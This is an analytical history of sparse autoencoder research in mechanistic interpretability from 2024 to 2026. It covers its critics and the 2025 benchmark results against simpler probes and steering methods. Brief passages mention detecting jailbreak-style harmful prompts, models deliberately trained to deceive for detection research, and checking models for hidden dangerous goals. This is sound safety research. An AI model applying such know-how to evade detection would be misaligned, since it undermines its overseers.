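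The list still offered a fair amount to researchers with other interests. Three of the theory projects concerned the learning coefficient, and a fourth related superposition to the shape of the loss. One of these ideas pointed towards weight decomposition. If many directions in a model's parameters turn out not to affect its loss, researchers might be able to use that to break the model into more interpretable parts. Heimersheim, who had just written about patching, suggested checking SAE latents against the model's weights to see whether they reflect the model or only the text used to train the SAE. Apollo cautioned that not everyone on the team considered every project a priority, and the list is evidence of interest rather than of time spent on the projects.

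By January 2025 the mood had changed somewhat. Sharkey and colleagues' review, which Apollo compiled for Schmidt Sciences, devoted several pages to the limits of dictionary learning and connected many of them to other methods. Training SAEs for every layer takes a lot of compute, so they suggested that it might be better to train models that are easier to decompose. They also wanted researchers to pay more attention to weights, because SAEs describe activations rather than mechanisms. They thought that the position of features relative to one another and the way structure develops in training might matter too. Contributors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and several smaller organisations, and the review carries a warning that it doesn't represent any individual author's view. But it suggests that the alternatives were well known and respectable, even though fewer people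 were working on them.

### Would SAE researchers otherwise have done this work?

SAEs crowded out other methods only if the people who took them up would otherwise have worked on something else in mechanistic interpretability rather than stayed out of the field.

Some of the people who worked on SAEs would clearly have been in the field even if SAEs had not become popular. The Google DeepMind researchers had spent months on factual recall, and Tom McGrath and Johnny Lin had also worked on interpretability before they turned to SAEs. Nanda's first group of MATS trainees had applied to study mechanistic interpretability around the time of the two autumn papers, so most of them would probably have worked on circuits or something similar.

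If every subject on the MATS paper lists had grown as fast as the lists as a whole between the winter and summer cohorts, the summer list would have had between five and six papers on SAEs and transcoders and about 11 on other interpretability. It actually had 11 on SAEs and transcoders and six on other interpretability, while interpretability's total share hardly changed. This rough comparison is consistent with scholars moving to SAEs from other interpretability projects rather than from other areas of AI safety.

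The same pattern would appear if MATS had simply recruited different mentors. The numbers are also too small to rule out chance, and the lists don't show what scholars who wrote SAE papers would have written instead. It might have been an excellent paper on DAS or a weak one on an unimportant circuit.

Other people probably entered the field because of SAEs. The engineering problems that Anthropic advertised may have attracted software engineers who would have had little reason to join a team that studied small circuits by hand. Free SAEs and Neuronpedia also made it easier for others to start. Some of these newcomers later worked on circuits or other ways of decomposing models, so SAEs may have brought people to competing methods.

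Sparse autoencoders most plausibly crowded out other approaches among students and junior researchers who had already chosen mechanistic interpretability and were looking for a project. Crowding out is much less plausible for architecture research, which had trouble competing on performance, or for weight decomposition, which had barely begun. The size of the effect is unknown even for students and junior researchers, because no one appears to have surveyed them about what they would have done instead.

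## The critics of 2024 and the replies they received

Several researchers argued in 2024 that effort was going to the wrong places, but they disagreed about which. Three of their complaints are easy to confuse: that too much AI safety research was interpretability, that too much interpretability research was about SAEs, and that SAE research rested on an untested assumption. A person can accept any one of these and reject the others. For example, someone who wants fewer people in interpretability may still think SAEs are its best method. Hardly anyone made the second complaint outright, and the best-known critic, Stephen Casper, made a different objection from all three.

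### Casper's objection to Anthropic's SAE research

On 5 May 2024 Casper, who had written a 12-part series on interpretability for engineers, published the probabilities he gave to ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might do. Templeton and colleagues' paper on Claude 3 Sonnet came out later that month. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, judged that it had done three of the ten, the same three he had thought more likely than not.

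Casper still thought the paper fell short of expectations, and gave it a score of −0.74. Under his rule, a prediction with probability p earned 1 − p points if the paper fulfilled it and −p points if it didn't. The total is therefore the number of fulfilled predictions minus the sum of the probabilities. The paper fulfilled three, so the probabilities must have added up to 3.74. A shortfall that small could easily be luck. For example, if he had given 90% to each of the three fulfilled predictions and 15% to each of the other seven, and they were independent, the score would typically land about one point above or below zero. His case depends much more on what was missing from the paper than on the score.

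Casper most wanted a competitive test. Anthropic's researchers had found latents related to safety, which he accepted as a proof of concept, but they hadn't shown that SAEs could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as other methods could. He argued that interpretability will help safety only if it is useful in practice and can compete with other ways of doing the same job. Anthropic had published striking examples instead of such comparisons, yet it promoted the work heavily as safety research. Casper was starting to wonder whether "safety washing", or using research to score points with the press and government, explained the team's agenda better than practical safety work did.

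He was largely right about the comparisons, because Templeton and colleagues had tested their latents only against weak baselines. His suspicion about motives has much less support, because a team that wanted to finish the basic science before testing applications would also have published examples without strong baselines.

Casper asked for different SAE experiments, which would not require fewer SAE researchers. He wrote that he didn't think SAE research was misguided, and he praised Marks and colleagues for testing SAEs on practical tasks that they had not cherry-picked.

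One commenter asked whether steering Claude by turning up latents already counted as a practical task. Casper answered that a proper test would specify the desired changes in advance, then compare SAEs with fine-tuning, ordinary steering vectors and other editing methods. He admitted that a fair comparison would be hard, because an SAE takes a lot of compute to train before anyone can use it to make an edit.

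Another commenter defended Anthropic's priorities, arguing that it was important to find out whether SAEs would work better or worse on larger models, since people could have argued for either beforehand. Independent researchers could run some of the other experiments, the commenter said, but not that one. This is a good reason for a large laboratory to do the scaling first, but a weaker reason to leave out baselines, because outsiders couldn't make the missing comparisons on Claude 3 Sonnet and Anthropic could have tested a linear probe with little effort. The commenter added that Casper's case would become more convincing if Anthropic made no significant progress on evaluating its approach within a year.

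Casper also thought Anthropic's publicity had misled people outside the field. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the UK Parliament that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem of AI models, and a letter to President Biden contained the same claim. Commenters objected that this was the firm's error, since Anthropic's Chris Olah had told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained. One said that two people connected with the claim had later admitted it was false. Casper called the objections basically fair, but still thought that statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contributed to the misunderstanding. The claim predated the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, which appeared the day he wrote, so only Anthropic's earlier work could have contributed to it.

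Another commenter shared some of Casper's concerns but was more interested in how publicity affects research. This commenter thought people systematically overrated Anthropic's interpretability papers, which seemed especially harmful in a field that hopes to detect subtle and dangerous failures. The commenter would probably have preferred less excitement about this style of work, and wanted more people to build useful tools, even modest ones.

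### Whether the field was too large for its results

That last comment nearly says that mechanistic interpretability had attracted too many people. MATS had already concluded this about its own winter cohort. *mech interp lacks good paradigms*, a 2024 post, reports that some people considered the field "over-subscribed" compared with other technical AI safety work. Its author had entered AI safety through mechanistic interpretability and understood why others did the same, since the work needs little compute and gives quick feedback.

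Doubts about the field's results predated the excitement of 2024. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue, opened with the argument that current work explained too little of models' performance to be useful. The participant who argued this found the first dictionary learning results encouraging but still held this view.

The argument continued in the comments beneath "Sparsify", a research agenda that Lee Sharkey published in 2024. A commenter worried that the agenda assumed SAEs worked. Sharkey replied that he wasn't convinced they were the final answer, but that they were the best available method for ambitious interpretability and that scientists often learn from imperfect methods. He also pointed out that the agenda supported work on why sparsity should lead to short, understandable explanations, although he didn't currently intend to do that work himself. An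 assumption can stay untested in this way even when nobody is dogmatic about it, because the people who rely on it would welcome a test but plan to work on other things.

The commenter then offered to bet that small improvements to SAEs would never produce short, understandable explanations that recovered more than 75% of the training compute behind part of a model. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 scored about 10% on a similar measure using the SAE's own reconstruction, which is much easier to produce than an explanation a person can follow.

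Sharkey asked whether any method could reach 75%, because the problem might be the goal rather than SAEs. The commenter saw no clear reason it should be impossible, but gave full success only about a 5% chance before AI massively speeds up the research, and perhaps 10% before AI makes human researchers obsolete. The commenter still thought ambitious interpretability was a decent bet overall, but was concerned that the field was "massive" and that many people believed it was much further along than its results showed.

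Even a 5% chance of success may justify a large field if success would be valuable enough. The case for adding one more researcher depends on how much that person would improve the odds, which the commenter didn't estimate. "Massive" is also debatable, because Anthropic's and MATS's estimates imply that only about a tenth of technical AI safety researchers worked on mechanistic interpretability, although the field's share of MATS trainees was much larger.

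The point about mistaken beliefs is harder to answer. If newcomers choose mechanistic interpretability because they overestimate its progress, more of them will choose it than if they had accurate information. But this complaint is about how much of AI safety research goes to mechanistic interpretability. The commenter also doubted SAEs, but did not say that interpretability researchers should move from SAEs to probes or circuits.

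### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith was working on SAEs at Google DeepMind when he wrote *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), an essay giving his own views rather than his team's. He thought there was good evidence that models represent many features as directions in their activations. He distinguished this from the more ambitious claim that models represent everything this way, and that each direction has a meaning that a person could understand on its own.

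If the ambitious claim were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe a model. Researchers could then check every feature and declare the model safe if none was dangerous, a plan known as enumerative safety. Elhage and colleagues had suggested something like it in 2022. Smith argued that the ambitious claim was probably false and that the plan might therefore fail even with a perfect SAE.

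One of his reasons was that models may combine simple properties. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes using three features for colour and three for shape. An SAE with too many latents might instead learn nine, one for each combination. With 20 colours and 20 shapes, it might learn 400 where the model uses only 40, and the longer list would not make the model any easier to understand.

Some variables may also have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step may use a counter to track the repetitions. If a language model has something similar, a researcher who looks only at the text that activates it will struggle to work out what it does.

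Finally, a model may know how to do something without representing that knowledge anywhere in particular, an idea Smith took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because it searched many moves ahead. It must represent the chosen move somewhere, but it may have no single representation of the reasons for choosing it. Many animals behave in ways that help them pass on their genes without representing that goal. If a language model pursued a dangerous goal in this way, no latent would represent the goal, and checking every latent would miss it.

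These examples show that the ambitious claim could fail, but not that it does fail in language models. Smith himself said he would be fairly surprised to find a literal search like AlphaZero's inside one. Google DeepMind's earlier work on factual recall is more relevant evidence, because the researchers could read a fact from the activations without learning how the model had looked it up.

Smith wasn't sure anyone would defend the ambitious claim if asked directly, but he thought researchers often relied on it, for example when they judged each latent separately by the text that activated it. Anthropic's July 2024 update contains some reasoning of the kind he had in mind. Olah observed that the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but that Claude also knew about street intersections and small coffee shops, and that each neighbourhood must have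 at least a hundred of these. He inferred that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found. Smith objected that this follows only if a model needs a separate direction for everything it can recall.

The disagreement affects how a laboratory should use its compute. More efficient SAEs would reveal much of what was missing if Olah was right, although he thought the rarest features might still not be found. If Smith was right, some of the money spent on larger SAEs would produce a longer list of features but little extra understanding.

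Smith mentioned the concentration of research mainly to explain why the assumption mattered. He wrote that finding linear features had quickly become the dominant paradigm in mechanistic interpretability, and that "quite a large pool" of the field's talent and resources was going into it. He wanted researchers to be clear about the bet they were making, but he didn't ask them to stop. SAEs can be useful even if the ambitious claim is false, because researchers can find examples of worrying behaviour when only some features are readable. To guarantee safety, they would need all features to be readable.

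Anthropic had published a partial answer in April, before Smith wrote his essay. In it, Tom Henighan compared superposition with caloric theory, which held that heat was a massless substance whose parts repelled one another. The theory was wrong, but it explained many observations, including the flow of heat from hot objects to cold ones, and helped to correct Newton's calculation of the speed of sound. In 1824 Sadi Carnot used it to analyse steam engines, work that led to the second law of thermodynamics about 30 years later. Henighan thought researchers might well disprove superposition too, but he concluded that working with it could still produce practical gains in safety and lasting knowledge.

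The comparison is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a doubtful theory makes the work worthless, but Smith didn't think that. It also shows which results are likely to last. Carnot's limit on an engine's efficiency survived the end of caloric theory because it depends on the temperatures the engine works between, not on what heat is made of. Similarly, a latent that helps a company catch harmful requests will still do so if superposition turns out to be wrong. But a claim that a model is safe because nobody found a dangerous latent would not survive, because it depends on the doubtful part of the theory.

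Henighan had also chosen an example in which a wrong theory turned out well, so it can't show how often this happens or how many people should work on one theory at a time. But he agreed with the critics that tests were needed. He expected the field's first theories to be wrong, and thought that designing experiments to disprove them would be a central challenge.

### The boundaries of the field

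In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) examined who belonged to mechanistic interpretability and whose work its members ignored. They found that people used the term in four ways: for research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a model, for any research on a model's internals, for research by members of a particular community, and for all interpretability research. Estimates of the field's size can differ greatly depending on which meaning is used.

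Saphra and Wiegreffe concluded that the mechanistic interpretability community was often reinventing older methods and repeating older debates. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, had been publishing analyses of neural language models since at least 2016. They had their own workshop from 2018 and a track at a major conference from 2020. They used probes, studied single neurons and tested their findings by changing activations. The mechanistic interpretability community began with image models, moved to language in 2021, and published mainly on blogs and forums until mid-2023. Many of its members came from outside NLP because they were worried about AI risk, and popular guides for newcomers covered language model research only from 2021 or 2022 onward.

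SAEs were one of their examples. They wrote that Anthropic's work often becomes a focus for mechanistic interpretability, and listed 11 works from 2024 that followed the SAE results of Bricken and colleagues. They also cited seven earlier papers, from 2018 to 2023, as evidence that NLP researchers had long been interested in sparse representations.

The older research probably contained lessons that SAE researchers needed. NLP researchers had learned that, without careful experimental design, many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. They responded with better baselines and stricter probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe described the SAE as an unsupervised relative of the linear probe, with several of the same weaknesses. A researcher who knew this history might have asked for Casper's comparisons in 2023.

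But the division wasn't complete, since more established researchers such as David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov also worked with SAEs. Saphra and Wiegreffe sorted papers into communities by their authors' networks and backgrounds, so their account is better evidence of a social divide than of how reading more would have changed SAE researchers' work.

Saphra and Wiegreffe's remarks on incentives are probably the closest thing from 2024 to an accusation of herding. They found it unsurprising that NLP researchers had begun to call their own work mechanistic, because students need advisers and funders need people to fund. However, a researcher can adopt a label without changing methods, and this part of the argument wasn't about SAEs. Saphra and Wiegreffe also didn't want the newer community to shrink. They credited it with making interpretability popular and hoped that the two groups would work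 together.

### The "monoculture" charge and the case for concentration

By the end of 2024, the prominence of SAEs was common knowledge. In the abstract of *Sparse Autoencoders*, a talk at a December workshop, Nanda (2024) called them "a big focus" of recent mechanistic interpretability. But it is hard to find anyone that year who said that this focus was too large and that interpretability researchers should work on something else. Open Philanthropy asked for more variety in early 2025, and later critics, including Dan Hendrycks, were blunter. *SAE vs. RepE* describes his criticism of Anthropic's focus on SAEs.

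No known text from 2024 calls SAE research a monoculture. The word appears in *intellectual diversity in ai safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter disputes that AI safety as a whole is one. Smith's phrase "dominant paradigm" is the nearest equivalent from 2024, but he used it to describe the field, not to condemn it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a later retrospective, came closer to condemnation when it described researchers giving up hope of "One True Technique".

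*mech interp lacks good paradigms* uses the work of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn to argue that concentrating on one approach also has benefits. Without a shared framework, or paradigm, researchers collect facts more or less at random and may draw incompatible conclusions from the same data. A paradigm gets them to study the same problems in a standard way, and the problems it can't solve help them find the next paradigm. The post, written by someone doing circuit analysis with SAEs, expresses fair confidence that superposition is correct but says the evidence isn't yet good enough to make it a paradigm. SAEs might simply be clustering activations. If animals differed only in leg and tail length, for instance, an SAE might learn one latent for each species and miss the two measurements that explain all of them.

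Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, used Kuhn to describe the field's history. In his account, researchers concentrated on neurons until about 2021, when neurons with several meanings became too serious a problem to ignore. Superposition and SAEs then offered a solution, which researchers spent the next few years improving. Problems built up again. Small SAEs missed features, large ones split them into pieces, and nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature. Sharkey thought this second approach had entered a crisis by 2025 and hoped that splitting up a model's weights would resolve it.

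Sharkey was explaining the concentration rather than defending it, but his history could support a defence. Many people working on the same method may find its weaknesses sooner than a more scattered field would. In a 2025 podcast interview (AXRP episode *41*), Sharkey recalled that the community "got quite excited" about SAEs while his own team, among the people closest to the method, was noticing conceptual problems with it.

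This defence is difficult to test because it would justify the work of 2024 as ordinary scientific progress if SAEs fulfilled their early promise, or as a useful step towards a crisis if they failed. Kuhn's account doesn't cover how many people a paradigm needs. A shared framework can also hold a field back. Sharkey thought that mechanistic interpretability had inherited most of its ideas from computational neuroscience, which had made limited progress despite many years of work. In the comments beneath Sharkey's post, Adam Shai questioned whether splitting up weights was very different from splitting up activations. Another commenter asked, much as Saphra and Wiegreffe had, why the community mostly ignored interpretability research by outsiders.

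## Effort moves again, December 2024 to 2026

In December 2024 Nanda gave a workshop talk, subtitled "Assessing the evidence", on how well SAEs had worked over the past year, what their biggest problems were and what the field should do next. There was still little evidence comparing SAEs with other ways of doing the same job, which Casper had asked for in May. By the end of March 2025 three groups of researchers, two of which included Nanda, had published such comparisons, and SAEs had done worse than the other methods in most of them.

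### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their results in March 2025. They had put much of their energy into SAEs, but had no list of a model's true features to check them against. They reasoned that SAEs should already make some ordinary task easier if they were ever going to help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model. They looked for a downstream task that other people cared about and that seemed to suit SAEs, and chose detecting whether a user wants a chat model to help with something harmful.

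The usual tool for this job is a dense probe, a linear probe that uses every dimension of the activations. It can learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples in its training data. The team found one such difference in its own data, where some harmless prompts were questions but all the harmful ones were instructions. A dense probe might learn to treat a question mark as a sign that a prompt is harmless. A probe restricted to a few latents is less able to learn such differences, so the researchers expected it to do better on unfamiliar prompts.

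They trained their probes on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts. Both sets mixed harmful and harmless requests. Some harmful requests came with extra text meant to get round the model's safeguards, and some harmless ones looked harmful. The out-of-distribution prompts came from different collections than the training prompts and used different kinds of extra text.

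The team scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The dense probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set.

No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit it and also did well on new prompts from the same distribution, but they did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the out-of-distribution set. The team wondered whether its SAEs lacked the right latents because they were trained on ordinary text instead of conversations. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

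Probes on five or more latents came most of the way to the dense probe's score, and the best single latent from a fine-tuned SAE occasionally came close. The change of prompts hurt the sparse probes more than the dense probe, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The researchers also trained dense probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the real activations. These probes did almost as well on familiar prompts, but their AUROC on the out-of-distribution set was lower by 0.048, or by 0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE, because the SAEs had lost some of the information the task required. On that set, a probe on the real activations put roughly one pair of prompts in a thousand in the wrong order, compared with about one in 20 for a probe on the original SAE's reconstructions.

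SAEs did help the team clean its data. The researchers noticed the problem with questions because one of the latents that best separated the two datasets seemed to respond to question marks. Correcting such differences before the final comparison probably helped the dense probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, although the team thought it could have found the problems in other ways.

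### Probing on 113 datasets

A single task might suit SAEs badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They did the work at MATS, with Nanda as senior author.

Anyone who tries enough SAEs on enough tasks will find a few that win by luck. To guard against this, the researchers picked whichever of five ordinary probing methods did best on validation data and used only that one on the test data. They then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the test scores rose.

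With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers then tried conditions in which a dense probe ought to struggle, with very few examples, very uneven classes or many wrong labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the average score in any of them.

They also did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test data differed in kind from the training data. One latent identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it hardly responded to the French phrase. A description such as "mentions of living rooms" made the latent sound more general than it was.

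In October 2024 Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting misuse related to biology. Its probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they adopted Anthropic's approach, the share of tasks on which SAE probes beat ordinary ones rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the researchers let those probes combine information from the whole prompt too, the share fell to 8.7%, so the apparent advantage of SAEs had come largely from using more of the text.

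The researchers also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer ones seemed slightly better for probing, but the difference could have been due to chance. SAE researchers had worked to improve reconstruction in 2024, but those improvements had made little visible difference to a task outside interpretability.

Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two negative results that others had published on downstream tasks. One was the MATS study that tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge from Gemma models. They also listed three positive results, each a detailed study of a single example. Researchers had been improving SAEs for more than a year with very little evidence about whether SAEs were more useful than simpler methods.

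### Steering towards 500 concepts

The best-known demonstration of SAEs was a version of Claude that Anthropic had steered to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simpler methods could steer models better. The team was mostly at Stanford and included Atticus Geiger, who had helped develop DAS.

AxBench took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents and used a language model to write training examples for each. It then compared how well different methods could detect a concept in a text and steer Gemma 2 to include the concept in its answers.

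A language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, responding to the request and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. A fluent answer that is all about the Golden Gate Bridge and ignores the question would score 2, 0 and 2, so its overall score would be 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.3.

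| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

The scores are averages over two layers in each of two Gemma models. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

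The detection results reflect the descriptions of latents as much as the latents themselves. Choosing latents with labelled examples, instead of by their published descriptions, closed about 90% of the gap to the best method, so in many cases a suitable latent existed under a different description. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the automatic descriptions tended to be about single words and to miss broader ideas. The detection test also wasn't very demanding, since counting words worked nearly as well as any other method.

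Choosing latents more carefully didn't improve steering. But most other ways of editing activations also did badly, and linear probes did worse than SAEs. The exception was a method the researchers had designed for the benchmark, which scored 0.543. The steering test is therefore evidence against using most activation steering in place of prompting, but weaker evidence for moving from SAEs to another interpretability method.

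Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, in May 2026. They used supervision to select and label the latents, which brought SAEs close to the LoRA score on the same benchmark. LoRA was itself well behind prompting in the original results, and using supervision gives up the SAEs' advantage of not needing labels. Still, the result supports the view that the original test underestimated what the latents could do.

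### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They wrote that their own probing results were disheartening but would not have been enough to make them change course. They gave more weight to the run of negative results on probing, steering and unlearning, and to how few successes there were against clear baselines, mostly in niche or contrived settings. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat the baselines.

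The team had also lost confidence that SAEs would reveal one true set of concepts. Weak activations of a latent often made no sense. Some latents also showed absorption, in which a latent for a general property fails to activate on certain examples because a more specific latent activates instead. The researchers doubted that anyone could fix all such faults, and weren't sure that a true set of concepts existed.

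They argued that a large investment in SAEs had made most sense when SAEs might have transformed everything else interpretability researchers wanted to do. Since that now seemed less likely, they speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs. They did not estimate how much the field had invested or how much it should have, so this is an informed opinion from people who had invested in SAEs themselves.

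They expected SAEs to remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and did not claim that everyone should stop working on them. They said they might return to the research themselves if someone made progress on the main faults. They wanted future SAE work to focus much less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on understanding what held SAEs back. They were encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, which made substantial progress on absorption with a fairly small change to the training loss. Nanda had also supervised that work.

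### Whether the tests were fair to SAEs

The announcement led to an argument on X, which Sam Marks, first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, copied into the announcement's comments. Tom McGrath of Goodfire objected that the attraction of SAEs was unsupervised learning, which can reveal something the researcher didn't already know. Nanda replied that people had also hoped SAEs would represent concepts crisply and break activations down completely, and that his team had tested those hopes.

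Marks disagreed that the probing experiments tested SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE broke a model's activations into human concepts perfectly, a probe on a few of those concepts might not generalise better than a dense probe. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts. If they don't, that is a limitation of interpretability in general, and a better SAE wouldn't help.

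Marks applied the same reasoning to baselines. A linear probe explains nothing about the model if people use it only as a classifier and don't examine the direction it has learned. He therefore thought that when such a probe beats an SAE, people should conclude that interpretability is less necessary than they believed, rather than that a different interpretability method would have been better.

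Smith and colleagues had already partly conceded this, writing that they were now much less sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe on unfamiliar prompts, perhaps because harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts. But Marks's objection doesn't explain all their results. The dense probes on SAE reconstructions could combine any number of concepts and still did worse than probes on the real activations, so that part of the failure was due to the SAEs.

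Nanda answered that his change of mind was based on many results, and that his team disagreed about how much the probing test should count. He still saw a large gap on an important task as a bad sign, because either harmful intent was not one of the model's concepts or the SAEs had failed to find it, and SAEs were no more useful in either case.

Another commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues made the related point that a model's concept of harm might be similar but not identical to the one in the labels. An SAE that captured the model's concept perfectly would then score worse than a probe trained on the labels, even though it represented the model more accurately. The commenter suggested that predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request, would be a fairer test. This would test SAEs on what they are meant to reveal, though someone could also train a linear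 probe to predict refusals.

Marks agreed that people who had seen SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety, the plan to check a complete list of a model's features, had good reason to be disappointed. He hoped instead that even a rough understanding could help when nobody has the labelled data to isolate a problem, as in his test of removing gender from a classifier of professions. But he acknowledged that a simple method based on deleting words had since performed well on that test, so the task had been easier than he thought. This made one of the few practical successes that critics had praised in 2024 look less impressive.

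*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) proposed a distinction between the tasks where SAEs succeed and those where they fail. SAEs do worse than simpler methods at detection, steering and unlearning, where the researcher chooses the concept in advance, but better when the researcher wants to find out which concepts matter. For instance, an SAE trained on headlines can produce a list of concepts such as protest, economic inequality and cats, which a linear probe can't do. The researcher can then check which of these concepts predict how many readers a headline attracts.

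This explains the results well, but the evidence for the positive half was thin. It came from two projects, one of them led by Rajiv Movva, who was also one of the paper's lead authors. Neither project settled whether SAEs find concepts better than simpler methods do, such as asking a language model to suggest some. Kantamneni and colleagues had also found that simple methods could match some of the discoveries. In a dataset of human and AI writing, a punctuation latent led them to notice that the AI texts ended in a full stop more often, but they later found that logistic regression revealed the same flaw. SAEs probably keep some advantage when a dataset has several hidden patterns, because a probe gives only one direction for each task. Neuronpedia also makes latents convenient to examine.

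Adrià Garriga-Alonso wrote in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that people had told him SAEs don't work and implied that he should study something else. He called this "an overcorrection". He argued that many latents make sense and that researchers can trace circuits through them if they keep track of what the SAE leaves out. He thought SAEs were the best attempt so far at finding a model's concepts, and that nobody could fully understand a model without finding those concepts.

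Garriga-Alonso hadn't joined in the excitement of 2024, and his MATS papers from that year were on other interpretability methods. SAEs had been no help in his own research on small recurrent networks, but he went on to co-write several papers about their faults and ways to test them. Because he took up the subject as others were leaving it, he is less likely to have been following fashion. But he was mostly defending what SAEs might become, for example with a better theory of how models represent concepts, and he didn't dispute that current ones perform worse than simple baselines.

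### An argument for spending less

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott used the SAE results to argue for investing less in mechanistic interpretability as a whole. They gave a reason to expect failure and cited past failures.

Their reason was that a modern AI model is a complex system, like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following individual molecules. A model's weights may take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. An explanation a billion times smaller than the model has to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. If it left out nothing important, engineers should have been able to build a far smaller model in the first place.

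This is a good argument against a short explanation of an entire model, but a less convincing one against a short explanation of one behaviour. The MATS researchers who found the direction that controls refusal described something useful in a sentence, without explaining anything else about the 13 models they studied.

The record included saliency maps, which are supposed to show which parts of an image a model relies on. In one study, they barely changed when researchers randomised some of the model's layers. The record also included a months-long study of one task in DeepMind's Chinchilla model, whose findings held up less well when the task's format changed slightly. SAEs were the most recent example. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns on all this work "roughly nonexistent" and recommended planning on the assumption that mechanistic interpretability will fail. They wanted the field's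 record to determine how much attention it received, and thought the enthusiasm of grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders had mattered too much.

They wrote that Google DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability, but the team had announced only that it was deprioritising basic research on SAEs and planned to work on other kinds of interpretability. The essay described the field's spending only as "millions of dollars" and didn't estimate how many people had worked in it, so readers can't work out a rate of return or tell how large a cut would be sensible.

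Hendrycks preferred representation engineering, an alternative he had helped to develop. It looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to monitor or change a model's behaviour, without first explaining its circuits. The DeepMind results offer some support for this approach, since the winning probe was a single pattern across all the activations. In AxBench, steering with such patterns did much worse than prompting, so those results offer less support.

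### Where the researchers went

Nanda's priorities had changed before his team's announcement. In the call for applications to his summer 2025 MATS stream, due at the end of February, he wrote that he had mainly wanted SAE projects in earlier rounds but was now less excited about them. His new list began with "thinking models", which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. He also wanted projects that tried to beat ordinary methods in a fair comparison on tasks unrelated to interpretability. Applicants could still propose SAE projects, and he was most interested in those that would measure or fix SAEs' basic problems.

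Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Lee Sharkey, who between them had co-written most of MATS's SAE papers in 2024, were all moving away from SAEs in 2025. Conmy wrote during the argument on X that he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general and had since done little mechanistic interpretability, working more on evaluations and other research on models' internals. Sharkey's group had given up on SAEs for theoretical reasons, according to Garriga-Alonso, and was splitting models' weights into components instead. If scholars' topics still followed their mentors' as closely as in 2024, these moves would have shifted much of the programme's interpretability research away from SAEs.

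Google DeepMind's team said it intended to explore thinking models, model diffing and "model organisms". Model diffing compares a model before and after further training to find out what changed. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to behave deceptively so that they can test ways of detecting deception.

Researchers could take up these subjects without abandoning SAEs. In his list for applicants, Nanda suggested using crosscoders to compare models. Crosscoders are similar to SAEs but learn from the activations of two models together. Google also continued to supply other researchers with SAEs, releasing Gemma Scope 2 after its own team had made SAEs a lower priority.

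*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published around the start of December 2025, described a broader change in the team's work. Over the previous year, the team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to what it called pragmatic interpretability. This meant choosing problems that matter for the safe development of artificial general intelligence and measuring progress on proxy tasks, tests that stand in for the real goal. The team invited other researchers to do the same and said much of the work would fall outside mechanistic interpretability.

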